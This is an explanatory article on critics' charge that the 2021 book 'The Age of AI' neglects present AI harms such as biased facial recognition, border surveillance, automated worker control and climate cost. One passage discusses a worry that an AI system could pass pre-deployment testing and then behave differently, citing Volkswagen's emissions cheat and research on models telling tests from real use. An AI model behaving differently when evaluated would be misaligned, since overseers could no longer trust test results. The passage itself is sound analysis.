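# The criticism that The Age of AI ignores the present harms of AI

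## The book, its authors and what critics meant by present harms

*The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* is a 2021 book by the diplomat Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They present artificial intelligence (AI) as a turning point in human thought and in relations between states. Critics concerned with civil rights, labour and corporate power replied that the authors had left out or played down the damage AI systems were already doing to people. The two fullest statements of that criticism are reviews published in December 2021, one by Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman in The American Prospect and the other by Marc Rotenberg, *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, in Issues in Science and Technology.

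### From a lecture on Go to a book

Kissinger, who was 98 when the book came out, had served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. Schmidt had run Google and then chaired its parent company, Alphabet. He had also just finished chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the Pentagon. Huttenlocher had founded Cornell Tech and was the first dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

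The project began with a lecture that Kissinger had meant to skip. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled that Schmidt, whom he hardly knew, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The lecturer was describing a computer program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon take on the world's champions. Kissinger, who knew nothing about AI, began holding informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities. These led to a smaller group of Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher that met regularly.

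Kissinger's first statement on AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, ran in the Atlantic in June 2018. It placed AI in a sequence of historical ages. He argued that printing had allowed reason and empirical inquiry to replace religious faith as the main way of explaining the world, and that machines whose conclusions nobody can explain might now displace reason. He worried that AI would misinterpret instructions and produce unintended results, change how people think and what they value, and reach its goals without being able to explain how. He wanted the US government to consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

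Kissinger's example of an unintended result was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced racist and sexist messages. This is close to what the critics later had in mind, but Kissinger treated it as a question of whether a machine can grasp context and did not ask how the messages affected the people they insulted.

The three men first published together in August 2019, with *The Metamorphosis* in The Atlantic. They called the AI revolution "unstoppable", a position they kept in the book. They did acknowledge some problems close at hand, writing that governments had gained an unprecedented capacity to monitor the movements of their populations, that even the West could move in that direction, and that automation might reduce opportunities for work. They also suggested a new field, "AI ethics", modeled on bioethics. Researchers were already working in a very similar field, and the first Conference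 on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency had met eighteen months earlier.

Little, Brown, an imprint of Hachette Book Group (2021), brought out *The Age of AI* on 2 November 2021, at 272 pages.

### Right answers without reasons

The book's argument starts from a technical change, the move from conventional software, whose rules a programmer writes, to machine learning. In machine learning, the programmer sets a goal and a way of scoring progress towards it, and the system adjusts a very large number of internal settings until its score improves. The system's answers can be right even though nobody writes down the resulting rule and it may not match any reason a person could state.

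The authors' example from games is AlphaZero, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no record of human play. After playing against itself for less than a day, it became stronger than any grandmaster or earlier chess program, using moves that experts found counterintuitive or simply wrong. Chess players now study its games for ideas.

The example from science is the antibiotic halicin. Collins's *Artificial Intelligence for Antibiotic Discovery* describes how researchers at MIT trained a model on data about which molecules stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then searched for a compound that would work and differ from the antibiotics to which bacteria have become resistant. When Schmidt told this story at the Council on Foreign Relations as a case of AI doing good, Kissinger interrupted to add that the scientists knew the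 drug worked but not why.

That interruption was Kissinger's main point. In the Enlightenment view of knowledge, people believe a conclusion because others can follow the reasoning and repeat it. With halicin, the conclusion came first, and the reasons came later or not at all. This leads to the book's largest claim, that to "faith and reason, AI adds a third" way of knowing the world (p. 178, quoted in Wink's reading notes, *The Age of AI*).

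How new this is is debatable. Wink also notes a comparison with Alexander Fleming, who at first had no idea how penicillin worked. In both showpieces, anyone can check the answer without understanding how it was reached, since a chess game has a clear result and a drug either kills the bacteria or doesn't. A rejected job application can't be checked this way, because nobody sees how the applicant would have done in the job.

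The authors apply the claim to arms control, politics and human identity. Arms control between nuclear powers relied on weapons being large and countable. AI software is neither, has civilian as well as military uses, and spreads easily, so the old methods of restraint may not work for it. In politics, the authors look mainly at network platforms, their term for large online services, such as search engines and social networks, that gain value as more people use them. These platforms run on AI and work across borders at a speed that national governments struggle to match. On human identity, Schmidt asked what happens to a child whose best friend is an AI toy. Kissinger's deepest concern was that people would hand the hard part of thinking to machines and lose the ability to do it themselves.

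Kumar's review lists the book's seven chapters, which show its emphasis. The book opens with "Where We Are", followed by a chapter on technology and human thought that covers the history of ideas. "From Turing to Today and Beyond" then explains how the technology works. The fourth chapter is "Global Network Platforms", and the fifth, "Security and World Order", is about war and deterrence. The last two are "AI and Human Identity" and "AI and the Future". No chapter is devoted to discrimination, policing or work. However, chapter titles are weak evidence of content, and questions about work do come up in the book, for instance about an AI that recommends bonuses and promotions.

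### Harm from systems already in use

Present harms are damage that AI systems have already done to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and the automated control of workers. Those who study them are sometimes called AI ethics critics, a loose label for researchers and advocates who share no common organisation. Whittaker and Suchman had in mind the AI-equipped barrier on the southern US border, police tracking of protesters, and the way Uber and Amazon control their workers. Rotenberg pointed to past discrimination that reappears in automated decisions on hiring, housing, medical care and criminal sentences. In these cases one can ask who lost what and which company or agency ran the system, questions that are hard to apply to Kissinger's worry about the fate of reason.

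Bias in an AI system becomes a present harm only when the system is used. In *Unmasking the bias in facial recognition algorithms*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini recounts how Amazon trained a résumé-screening model on the records of its past successful employees, who were mostly men. The model learned to reject résumés that contained the word "women". Amazon's engineers could not remove the bias, and the company did not adopt the system.

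Amazon's data caused problems because it accurately reflected the past. Data can also cause problems by leaving people out. A learning system improves by reducing its total error across all its training examples. If one group supplies only a twentieth of the examples, mistakes on that group barely affect the total, so the system can end up working poorly for that group and well for nearly everyone else. If the test examples have the same gap, the failure is hard to see in the overall accuracy figure.

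Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, showed how large such a failure could be. They tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. For test images they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which gave them a reasonable balance of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical classification of skin, and the researchers counted the upper three steps as darker. The products, as they stood in April and May 2017, made these errors:

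| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentary portraits. They made up 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru also examined, while lighter-skinned men made up 59.4%. If IBM's four error rates stayed the same but the test had the make-up of IJB-A, IBM's overall error would drop from 12.1% to about 5%, even though its product would still misclassify a third of darker-skinned women.

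The European portraits were generally of higher resolution than the African ones, which could have explained the gap, so the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Unrepresentative training data is a plausible cause, but this is an inference because none of the companies disclosed its training data. The study tested guesses about sex, which is a different task from recognising a particular person.

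Those numbers are now dated. Face recognition, which matches one photograph to another, has been tested separately, mainly by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2019 NIST reported that most of the algorithms it had tested performed differently across demographic groups. Some highly accurate search algorithms were exceptions, with no detectable difference in false matches, according to a summary of the study reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

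Accuracy has improved greatly since then, but the differences have shrunk less than one might expect. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results updated in March 2025, distinguishes two kinds of error. One is failing to link two photographs of the same person, often because of bad lighting or camera angle. The other is matching photographs of two different people, which happens even when the photographs are excellent. NIST gives the under-representation of a group in training data as one possible cause of these false matches.

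Patrick Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June 2026, described leading systems that find the right face among 12 million under reasonable conditions, but listed demographics among the caveats. He showed how often one algorithm, at a single fixed threshold, mistook one man aged 20 to 35 for another from the same country. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for men born in Ghana, some fifteen times higher. A police search may compare one face with millions. Against a million men of the same age and origin, those rates would produce roughly 40 false matches in the Polish case and 650 in the Ghanaian one. This is only a rough guide, since an operator can set a stricter threshold and some search systems do not work by one-to-one comparison.

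The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that followed false matches. Most of those arrested were Black, and the paper puts much of the blame on how the police used the software. In 2020, the year before the book came out, police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a system suggested him as a match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months behind bars for an assault he did not commit, and it took him two years to clear his name. It would be unfair to expect Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher to have known about every such case, but *Gender Shades* and NIST's 2019 study had been public for years.

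### Omission and minimisation

The critics make two charges that are easy to confuse. Whittaker and Suchman accuse the book of omission when they write in The American Prospect that there is "no mention of" the border wall, the tracking of protesters or the control of workers. They accuse it of minimisation, or raising a subject but treating it as minor, when they complain of "minimal engagement" with research on how AI amplifies inequality.

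Readers can check whether the book omits a subject by searching it, and a single sentence on the subject would refute the charge. Whether an omission matters is harder to judge. Any 272-page book leaves out a great deal, and an omission counts against its authors only if the subject belonged to the task they set themselves. Here that task was broad, since they promised readers the "basic vocabulary and concepts for an informed debate" about AI.

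A critic who accuses the book of minimising a harm already grants that the book mentions it, so quoting the passage does not refute the charge. The charge depends on how much space the authors give the harm, what they compare it with, and whether any of their recommendations would address it. Rotenberg makes this kind of complaint in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He accepts that the authors discuss bias, but objects that they treat it as "not such a big deal". Whittaker and Suchman's remark that references to race, gender and labour are "largely absent" falls somewhere between a charge of minimisation and one of omission, and testing it would require both counting the references and reading them.

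## Whittaker and Suchman's review in The American Prospect

In their review, "The Myth of Artificial Intelligence", Whittaker and Suchman criticize the omission of present harms as part of a larger argument. They argue that The Age of AI makes AI look superhuman and unstoppable, and that this picture hides the companies and workers behind the technology and helps those companies resist regulation.

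Both reviewers had worked in the technology industry. Whittaker founded Google's Open Research group and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University that studies the social effects of AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google employee involved with walkout protest leaves the company* (2019), she was heavily involved in the 2018 staff walkout over Google's handling of sexual misconduct and criticised the company's work for the Pentagon. Suchman, an anthropologist, spent twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, according to her AI Now Institute biography. In the 1980s she helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which opposed automating the command of nuclear weapons.

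Whittaker also had a government post by the time the review went online. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, had hired her to advise its chair, Lina Khan, on AI. Capacity's *Google faces dual Washington challenge as activist joins FTC* (2021) reported the hire on 5 November, and Khan announced it two weeks later. The authors' note in The American Prospect lists only Whittaker's NYU posts, perhaps because the November/December issue had already gone to press. The omission is relevant because the reviewers welcome the FTC's new willingness to act against concentrated power, and they warn that others could use the book's arguments against tech critics inside the Biden administration, a group that now included Whittaker.

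### From inevitability to regulation

Whittaker and Suchman begin their argument with a short history of the AI boom, which they date to about 2010. They say that the methods were decades old and that the new factor was the enormous amount of data and computing power held by a few companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google. If they are right, anyone who describes recent AI as a new kind of intelligence leaves out most of its cause.

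They then turn to the book's language. The authors say that AI cannot be "uninvented", and call technology whistleblowers "leakers and saboteurs". If AI is coming whatever anyone does, no company has to justify deploying it, and people who refuse it look timid. The reviewers answer that people had been refusing it with some success, through campaigns against facial recognition and the surveillance of workers. (Other reviewers dispute that the authors treat AI as inevitable.)

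In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, Suchman had explained how the word "AI" can hide human work. To build a system that distinguishes cats from dogs, people first sort huge numbers of photographs, often as piecework through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Software then looks for statistical regularities in each pile, such as the pointedness of the ears, and people judge the results. Suchman thought that calling this process "AI" made it seem magical and hid its limits. Success with cats and dogs is very little evidence that a system could help an army distinguish combatants from non-combatants, because those categories aren't stable in the way that "cat" and "dog" are.

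The reviewers' view of the technology has held up less well than their political argument. They described AI as brittle and accused The Age of AI of describing something "bordering on the divine" that bore no resemblance to the language models of the day. AI systems have since become far more capable, and the book's expectation of large changes looks sound. But the reviewers' political argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, because if a handful of companies control a very powerful technology, it matters even more who governs them.

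Whittaker and Suchman see three ways in which the book and the NSCAI's report serve those companies. Both present the companies' computing power as critical national infrastructure. Both propose spending that would enrich the companies and pay for university research, which gives academics a reason to stay friendly. Whittaker (2021) makes this point more fully in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, arguing that industry's dominance of AI research leaves its critics in a "treacherous position". Third, and most important to the reviewers, both make the companies seem too valuable to the nation to regulate or break up.

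### What the reviewers say is missing

The reviewers accuse the book of "minimal engagement" with research on inequality and of making "no mention" of the AI-equipped border wall, police using AI to "hunt and track protesters", or the control of workers at Uber and Amazon. They also say that it leaves out climate change and the climate costs of large AI systems, and that race, gender and labour are "largely absent" even from the history it tells.

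Whittaker and Suchman write that *The Age of AI* uses the Dutch East India Company and the exchange that traded its shares to illustrate a positive network effect, but leaves out the company's colonial killings and slave trading. Neither is obscure. In 1621 the company's forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade, and the historian Markus Vink published a long study of Dutch slave trading in the Indian Ocean in 2003. These are not present harms, and an author can explain share trading without them. But the omission fits the reviewers' complaint, because counting only the gains to people who join a network leaves out those who never chose to join.

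On inequality, the evidence available in 2021 included *Gender Shades* and NIST's tests of face recognition, which still find differences between groups.

The border system was public knowledge too. In July 2020, US Customs and Border Protection gave the start-up Anduril a contract for solar-powered towers that scan the border without an operator on site. After a two-year pilot with four towers, the agency planned to have 200 by 2022, according to AFP's *US installing AI-based border monitoring system* (2020). These plans show that the system existed and was growing, but not that it had injured anyone in particular. The objection is mainly about privacy. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objects to cameras pointed at towns, school playgrounds and backyards, and reports a plan to expand from 830 surveillance towers to 2,300 by 2034. The towers are now part of a $46 billion "smart wall",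 which the government is building while crossings are at their lowest in decades, according to Santana's *Trump administration’s $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (2026).

The best evidence from the time on the tracking of protesters is a June 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Six federal agencies told the office that they had used facial recognition on images from the unrest and protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020. They said they were looking for people suspected of crimes, so "hunt" is a stronger word than this evidence supports. More than 40 civil-rights groups, worried about everyone else in the crowd, signed a statement warning that face recognition allows persistent tracking and can discourage people from exercising their First Amendment rights. In *Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S.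 Commission on Civil Rights*, Bagchi later said that those concerns still held. By February 2025 some US cities had banned police use of the technology, but Biometric Update's *Study examines the need to balance innovation and privacy in facial recognition* described no wider agreement on rules.

The evidence on workers was more direct. In April 2019, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that Amazon had dismissed hundreds of people at one Baltimore warehouse in about a year for missing productivity targets. Amazon's lawyer wrote in a letter that its system tracked each person's rate and generated warnings and terminations automatically, although Amazon said supervisors could override them. In a 2016 study, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark described how Uber managed drivers through an app that assigned rides, set fares and could cut off drivers with low passenger ratings. A European Union directive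 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to require that a human make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, a rule that covers Uber's drivers but not Amazon's warehouse staff.

The evidence in 2021 was least settled on AI's harm to the climate. Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated in 2019 that training BERT, a Google language model that appears in the book, caused roughly the emissions of one passenger's flight across the United States. They put a far larger experiment, an automated search for a better model design, at nearly five times the lifetime emissions of a car. Google researchers replied in April 2021 that the search had emitted about 88 times less. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, published the same month, was broader and included mining and labour. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher could reasonably have thought the issue small in 2021. That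 is harder to think now, because the International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and would roughly double their consumption by 2030, mainly because of AI.

### The political evidence

The review risks circular reasoning. Whittaker and Suchman treat the book's omissions as a sign of a political agenda, then use the agenda to explain the omissions. To avoid this, they need evidence of the agenda from outside the book, and they look for it in Schmidt's other work.

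In March 2021 the NSCAI, chaired by Schmidt, recommended $40 billion of federal spending on AI and warned that China might overtake the United States. The reviewers could have developed this point further. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions to follow. The commissioners listed in NSCAI's *Final Report* include Andrew Jassy, who became Amazon's chief executive that July, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Suchman had told Hendrix in April that such people might well be there for their expertise but also had a stake in more funding. She thought talk of an arms race was useful to them because it turned spending on AI from a choice into a necessity.

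Parts of the NSCAI's report fit this account less well. Schmidt and Work worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to make the largest breakthroughs, which is close to the reviewers' complaint. They proposed a public research infrastructure to give more people access to data and computing power. The AI Now Institute (2021), writing with the research group Data & Society, doubted that the government could build one without further entrenching corporate control. If a public research cloud rented capacity from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it would bring those companies more business.

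The reviewers also cite the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt launched on 5 October 2021, four weeks before the book came out. They call it a "shadow lobbying organization" that made Schmidt's private views look official by reusing many of the commission's people. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) confirms the funding link by identifying SCSP as a subsidiary of another Schmidt foundation. The overlap on the board was smaller than the reviewers imply, since only two of its five members, Schmidt and Robert Work, had been commissioners. The staff are better evidence for their claim, as Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would carry on with Schmidt's backing. At least five more former commissioners were on the list of advisers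 that SCSP (2022) published the following February.

"Lobbying" is a less accurate description. US tax law penalises private foundations that lobby in the legal sense, and the project's stated purpose was to make recommendations. But it has tried to influence policy. In 2025, for example, it was urging a national strategy to beat China to fusion energy.

The comparison with the Cold War came from Schmidt's project itself, which took as its model the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, started by Nelson Rockefeller in 1956 and led by Kissinger. "We are at a similar historical moment today," Kissinger said at the launch of Schmidt's project. Whittaker and Suchman remember the Rockefeller project for its campaign to expand military spending, and they expect Schmidt to repeat that campaign with China in place of the Soviet Union. The Rockefeller panels also produced reports on education, the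 economy and democracy, so the precedent is less purely military than the reviewers suggest, but the parallel is fair, given Kissinger's own words.

The reviewers' last piece of evidence comes from the book itself, which they accuse of "product placement" for Google. They list AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaFold, BERT, Google Search, Google Translate, Google Assistant and a DeepMind project that saved energy in data centres. By contrast, Facebook appears with its flawed content moderation and Microsoft with the chatbot Tay. This is suggestive, especially the contrast, but DeepMind produced several of the most famous AI results of those years, and an author with no ties to Google would have chosen some of the same ones. Of the three feats that open Hachette's blurb for the book (a chess program, an antibiotic and AI-flown jets), only the chess program is Google's.

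### Motive and selection

Whittaker and Suchman conclude that selling this agenda "requires some willful ignorance". That is a claim about motive, and most of their evidence for it concerns who stood to gain. Gizmodo also attributed the book's tone to Schmidt's work for the government. An author's financial and political interests are a good reason to check what a book leaves out, but they can't establish why he left it out, because there may be a more innocent explanation for the same gaps. Kissinger, for example, had written about relations between states since the 1950s, so it would have been surprising if his book on AI had dwelt on warehouse quotas.

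The three authors' interests also differ. The reviewers note that Huttenlocher's college at MIT owed its existence to a $350 million gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, and that Huttenlocher chaired the MacArthur Foundation, which funds work to hold technology companies to account. They do not mention that he had been a director of Amazon since 2016, even though Amazon's treatment of its workers is one of the subjects they say the book omits. His directorship still does not prove a motive, but it is more relevant than anything they say about him.

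*Upholding Democratic Values*, a chapter of the NSCAI's March 2021 report, covers several of the subjects missing from the book. The commissioners cited both *Gender Shades* and NIST's 2019 study. They warned that automated screening at the border must not single people out by race or religion, and that police use of facial recognition could endanger freedom of speech and assembly. If Schmidt's interests explained the book's omissions, one would expect similar omissions in the commission's work.

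This makes it hard to argue that Schmidt was unaware of these problems or that his interests kept him from publicly acknowledging them. The reviewers have a partial answer, because the commissioners raised these harms as obstacles to public trust in systems they wanted the government to adopt, and asked for safeguards "to sustain public support for these uses". They did not consider going without the systems. The chapter also covers only government uses of AI, so it doesn't show what they thought about Amazon's warehouses.

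The review's argument from interests can also be used against Whittaker. She had joined an agency whose powers over technology companies the review defends, and she had left Google after a public conflict with its management. Neither fact makes the review's claims false, and readers still have to check them against the book, just as they have to check the book's claims against the evidence.

The simplest defence of the authors is that the book is short. Publishers Weekly's *The Age of A.I* calls it a "primer", and a primer can reasonably leave out a whole chapter on policing or labour. This defence is weaker against the charge of "no mention", since a sentence on the border towers would have taken almost no space, and the authors found room for eight examples from Google.

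The reviewers' best reply is that The Age of AI promises to equip readers for public debate. In 2021 that debate was largely about the subjects on the reviewers' list. California, for instance, passed a law on warehouse quotas that September, six weeks before the book came out. If the reviewers are right about the gaps, someone could finish the book without learning why legislators thought the law was necessary. That would be a serious failing in an introduction, whatever its authors' motives.

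## Marc Rotenberg's review and the authors' answers

Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer, founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which studies national AI strategies. Issues in Science and Technology published his review on 17 December 2021, nine days after Whittaker and Suchman's went online. He objects mainly to how the book treats problems it does mention. He sees an "apologia" throughout the book, by which he means a deliberate decision to pass over what is hard about AI. His main example is bias.

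### Bias and the pulse oximeter

Rotenberg calls the replication of past discrimination a "central problem" and lists what an answer might involve, without choosing among the options: better data, closer scrutiny of the people making decisions, limits on the use of AI, or changes in society at large. He complains that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher hardly seem to think an answer is needed. Their remarks sound dismissive in the order he presents them. He first quotes their remark that bias in technology "is not limited to AI", then notes that they go on to discuss the pulse oximeter, a medical device with no AI in it, and finishes with their statement that "bias besets all aspects of society".

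But Rotenberg ends the last quotation just where the authors contradict his reading of them. In the highlights from the book that Wink reproduces, they go on to say that bias "merits a serious response" in all those aspects of society. Just before that, they write that we should try to understand AI's errors, "not so we can forgive them but so we can correct them".

The pulse oximeter is also a better example than he allows. It clips to a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much of each is absorbed. Skin pigment absorbs light too. In December 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that, among patients with oximeter readings of 92 to 96%, blood tests found dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white ones. This is much like the failure in *Gender Shades*,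 and a reader could learn from the comparison that bias doesn't require a prejudiced designer.

The comparison doesn't show what AI adds to the problem. A blood test can reveal a wrong oximeter reading, but a wrongly rejected job application is hard to detect, and the same model may screen applicants for many employers. One of the authors' examples is a chess program that learns to overvalue its creator's favourite moves, which explains the mechanism clearly but involves no harm to anyone. Rotenberg's case would have been stronger if he had criticized examples like this one instead of cutting a quotation short.

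### Refusals of credit and jobs

Rotenberg's most serious accusation is that the authors think people "should simply accept, without explanation" an AI's decision to deny them credit or a job interview. He quotes no sentence in support, and the passages that Wink highlights seem to contradict him. In them, the authors describe such decisions as a danger. They write that people may get a "Kafkaesque feeling" when institutions make "life-shaping decisions" about jobs, car loans and home loans that no human can explain. They also say that explanations give people meaning, and that justice depends on applying moral principles openly.

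Rotenberg may have had another passage in mind, and the authors do sometimes sound relaxed about opacity. They say that humans will remain unaware of what a learning system has learned, then add, "While this may be disconcerting, it should not be". They reason that artists, athletes, mechanics and parents often can't explain what they know either. Rotenberg quotes the sentence about humans remaining unaware but leaves out the reassurance, which is better evidence for his claim.

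The comparison with human intuition is weak for the decisions Rotenberg cares about. A footballer doesn't need to explain a pass, but US law has required lenders since the 1970s to give rejected applicants specific reasons. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that this duty applies even when a lender uses an algorithm too complex to explain. US employers generally have no such duty to applicants they reject.

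The authors and their critics also have different reasons for wanting AI decisions explained. The authors worry that unexplained decisions will leave people feeling powerless and confused. The critics worry that a decision may be wrong or discriminatory, and that the person affected can't prove it without knowing the reasons.

### Testing systems that nobody can explain

The authors propose overseeing opaque AI systems as societies already oversee human professionals. Developers would have to show through testing that an AI was reliable before anyone could use it, and auditors would monitor it afterwards. Rotenberg says this sidesteps the debate about transparency, because a clever system could pass the test and then behave differently. He cites Volkswagen, whose cars ran their full pollution controls only when their software detected an emissions test, and Uber, whose Greyball tool used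 data from its app to evade officials.

People at both companies chose to cheat, so neither case shows an AI cheating on its own. That part of the argument was speculation in 2021. It is less speculative now because Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models can often tell a test from real use, which a system would need to do to cheat.

Still, the Volkswagen case also supports the authors' position. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes on the road, without reading the software. This resembles the "compliance monitoring" the authors recommend, which Rotenberg leaves out when he describes their proposal as licensing.

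Testing works better for some harms than for others. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need to see inside the products they tested, and an auditor could run the same kind of test before a product went on sale. But a rejected applicant can't learn from the error rate for a whole group whether the system was wrong about her. To challenge the decision, she needs the reasons for it, which certification doesn't provide.

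Rotenberg also objects to the authors' statement that search is optimised for the user's benefit, because search companies have their own interests in selling advertising, promoting their services and keeping people on their sites. He prefers systems like the Library of Congress Classification, whose rules both librarians and readers know. That standard is hard for a search engine to meet, because spammers would exploit a fully public ranking formula. But his point about advertising is fair, especially since a former head of Google co-wrote the book.

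### The contrast with Kissinger's 2018 essay

Rotenberg admired Kissinger's 2018 essay in The Atlantic and thinks the book lacks its sense of alarm. He quotes Kissinger's warning that AI would make mistakes "faster—and of greater magnitude—than humans do", and says that this sentiment is "nowhere to be found" in The Age of AI. That is wrong, because the book makes nearly the same point when it says that stock-trading algorithms react faster than the most skilled trader and occasionally make errors "potentially far beyond the worst human error".

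The recommendations show the change of emphasis. In 2018 Kissinger wanted a commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision. The book also proposes a commission, but its first task is to keep the country "intellectually and strategically competitive in AI", and its second is to study AI's cultural effects. Rotenberg ends his review by saying that the work Kissinger called for "is still to be done", so he evidently didn't think Schmidt's NSCAI had done it.

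Even so, the contrast between the 2018 essay and the book does little to support the charge about present harms. The essay contained little about discrimination or the treatment of workers, so the book could have kept all of the essay's alarm and still had the gaps that the critics complain about.

### The exchange at the Council on Foreign Relations

On 20 December 2021, three days after his review appeared, Rotenberg questioned Kissinger and Schmidt at their online Council on Foreign Relations event. Huttenlocher did not take part. Rotenberg mentioned the review and the European Union's draft law on AI, and asked how the United States could develop policies that "help advance democratic values in the realm of AI".

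Kissinger replied that a government's first objective in dealing with other governments had to be security, so that none of them gained a dominant position. He thought applying democratic values to AI was a very important subject but said, "I don't yet know how to approach it". He added that he might have the beginning of an answer in two years.

Schmidt thanked Rotenberg for his leadership and said economists, philosophers, biologists and anthropologists needed to join the computer scientists, because "we're playing with human beings". He said he had ridiculed the European draft because rules that tough would "effectively kill the AI industry in Europe". He asked the audience to imagine all AI development taking place in China or elsewhere in Asia, where ideas about privacy and surveillance are very different. He said the West had to write down what it cared about and make sure it won.

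Neither man addressed bias, but neither Rotenberg nor anyone else at the event asked about it, so it would be unfair to call this evasion. Rotenberg had accused both men of playing down bias three days earlier, but at the event he asked them a broader question.

Schmidt's answer was still relevant to the charge. The draft he had ridiculed, which the European Commission published in April 2021, set special requirements for AI used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Developers would have had to check their data for possible bias. In his answer, Schmidt didn't say what he would do instead about the harms these rules were meant to prevent, though someone can care about those harms and still think the rules badly designed.

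Schmidt used the word "biases" later in the event, but he meant flaws in human thinking, such as people's tendency to half-believe a video after learning that it is false. He said AI would discover all these weaknesses because someone would find a way to use them. He thought lawmakers and regulators, not businesses, should decide whether to allow it.

Schmidt came closest to his critics when he talked about social media. He said that a company trying to maximise revenue has to maximise engagement, which it does by maximising outrage: "The system learned how to be outrageous." This is a present harm, and Schmidt explained it much as an AI ethics critic would, by looking at the company's goal and how it profited. The same reasoning applies to warehouses where software enforces a quota of packages per hour, but he didn't extend it to them.

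Doug Henwood, who watched the event as a journalist, described it in The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* as a mixture of Schmidt's enthusiasm for technology and Kissinger's "central European gloom". He thought Rotenberg was mostly right about the book but "not entirely accurate", since some of Kissinger's gloom had survived in it. He also found Rotenberg's question odd, because democracy depends on open debate and AI seemed a poor fit for that. He accurately reports that Kissinger had no answer and that Schmidt soon turned to attacking European regulation, but he leaves out Schmidt's call for other disciplines and his remarks on surveillance.

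Henwood argued that AI doesn't work nearly as well as its promoters claim. He mentioned two present harms, GPT-3's sometimes racist answers and the pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber in Arizona, but mostly as evidence that the technology was poor. This part of his article has dated badly, because language models are now far better than GPT-3 was and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US cities. Rotenberg's criticism doesn't depend on AI working badly, since an accurate system can still refuse someone a loan without giving a reason.

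### Later interviews and writing

Kissinger and Schmidt didn't mention The American Prospect's review at the Council event, and Schmidt didn't mention it in two long interviews about the book. But in one of them, *Eric Schmidt* (2022), an episode of PBS's Firing Line, Margaret Hoover asked him about some of the harms that most concern the critics. She said that the US government had warned that hiring software could discriminate against disabled people, and that algorithms used to decide bail might perpetuate racial inequality. She asked why he was optimistic that these problems would be solved.

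Schmidt answered that "hundreds and hundreds of people" were working on the problems Hoover had "rightly" described, and that various techniques should be able to solve them. Then he changed the subject: "What I'm actually worried about are the unintended effects of things." He went on to discuss social media, jobs, national security and what it means to be human. This answer is better evidence of minimisation than anything Rotenberg quotes from the book, because Schmidt accepted that the harm was real but left it to others and said he was worried about other things.

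His optimism is also hard to justify for bail. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, showed that an imperfect risk score generally can't meet several reasonable standards of fairness at once if groups have different rearrest rates.

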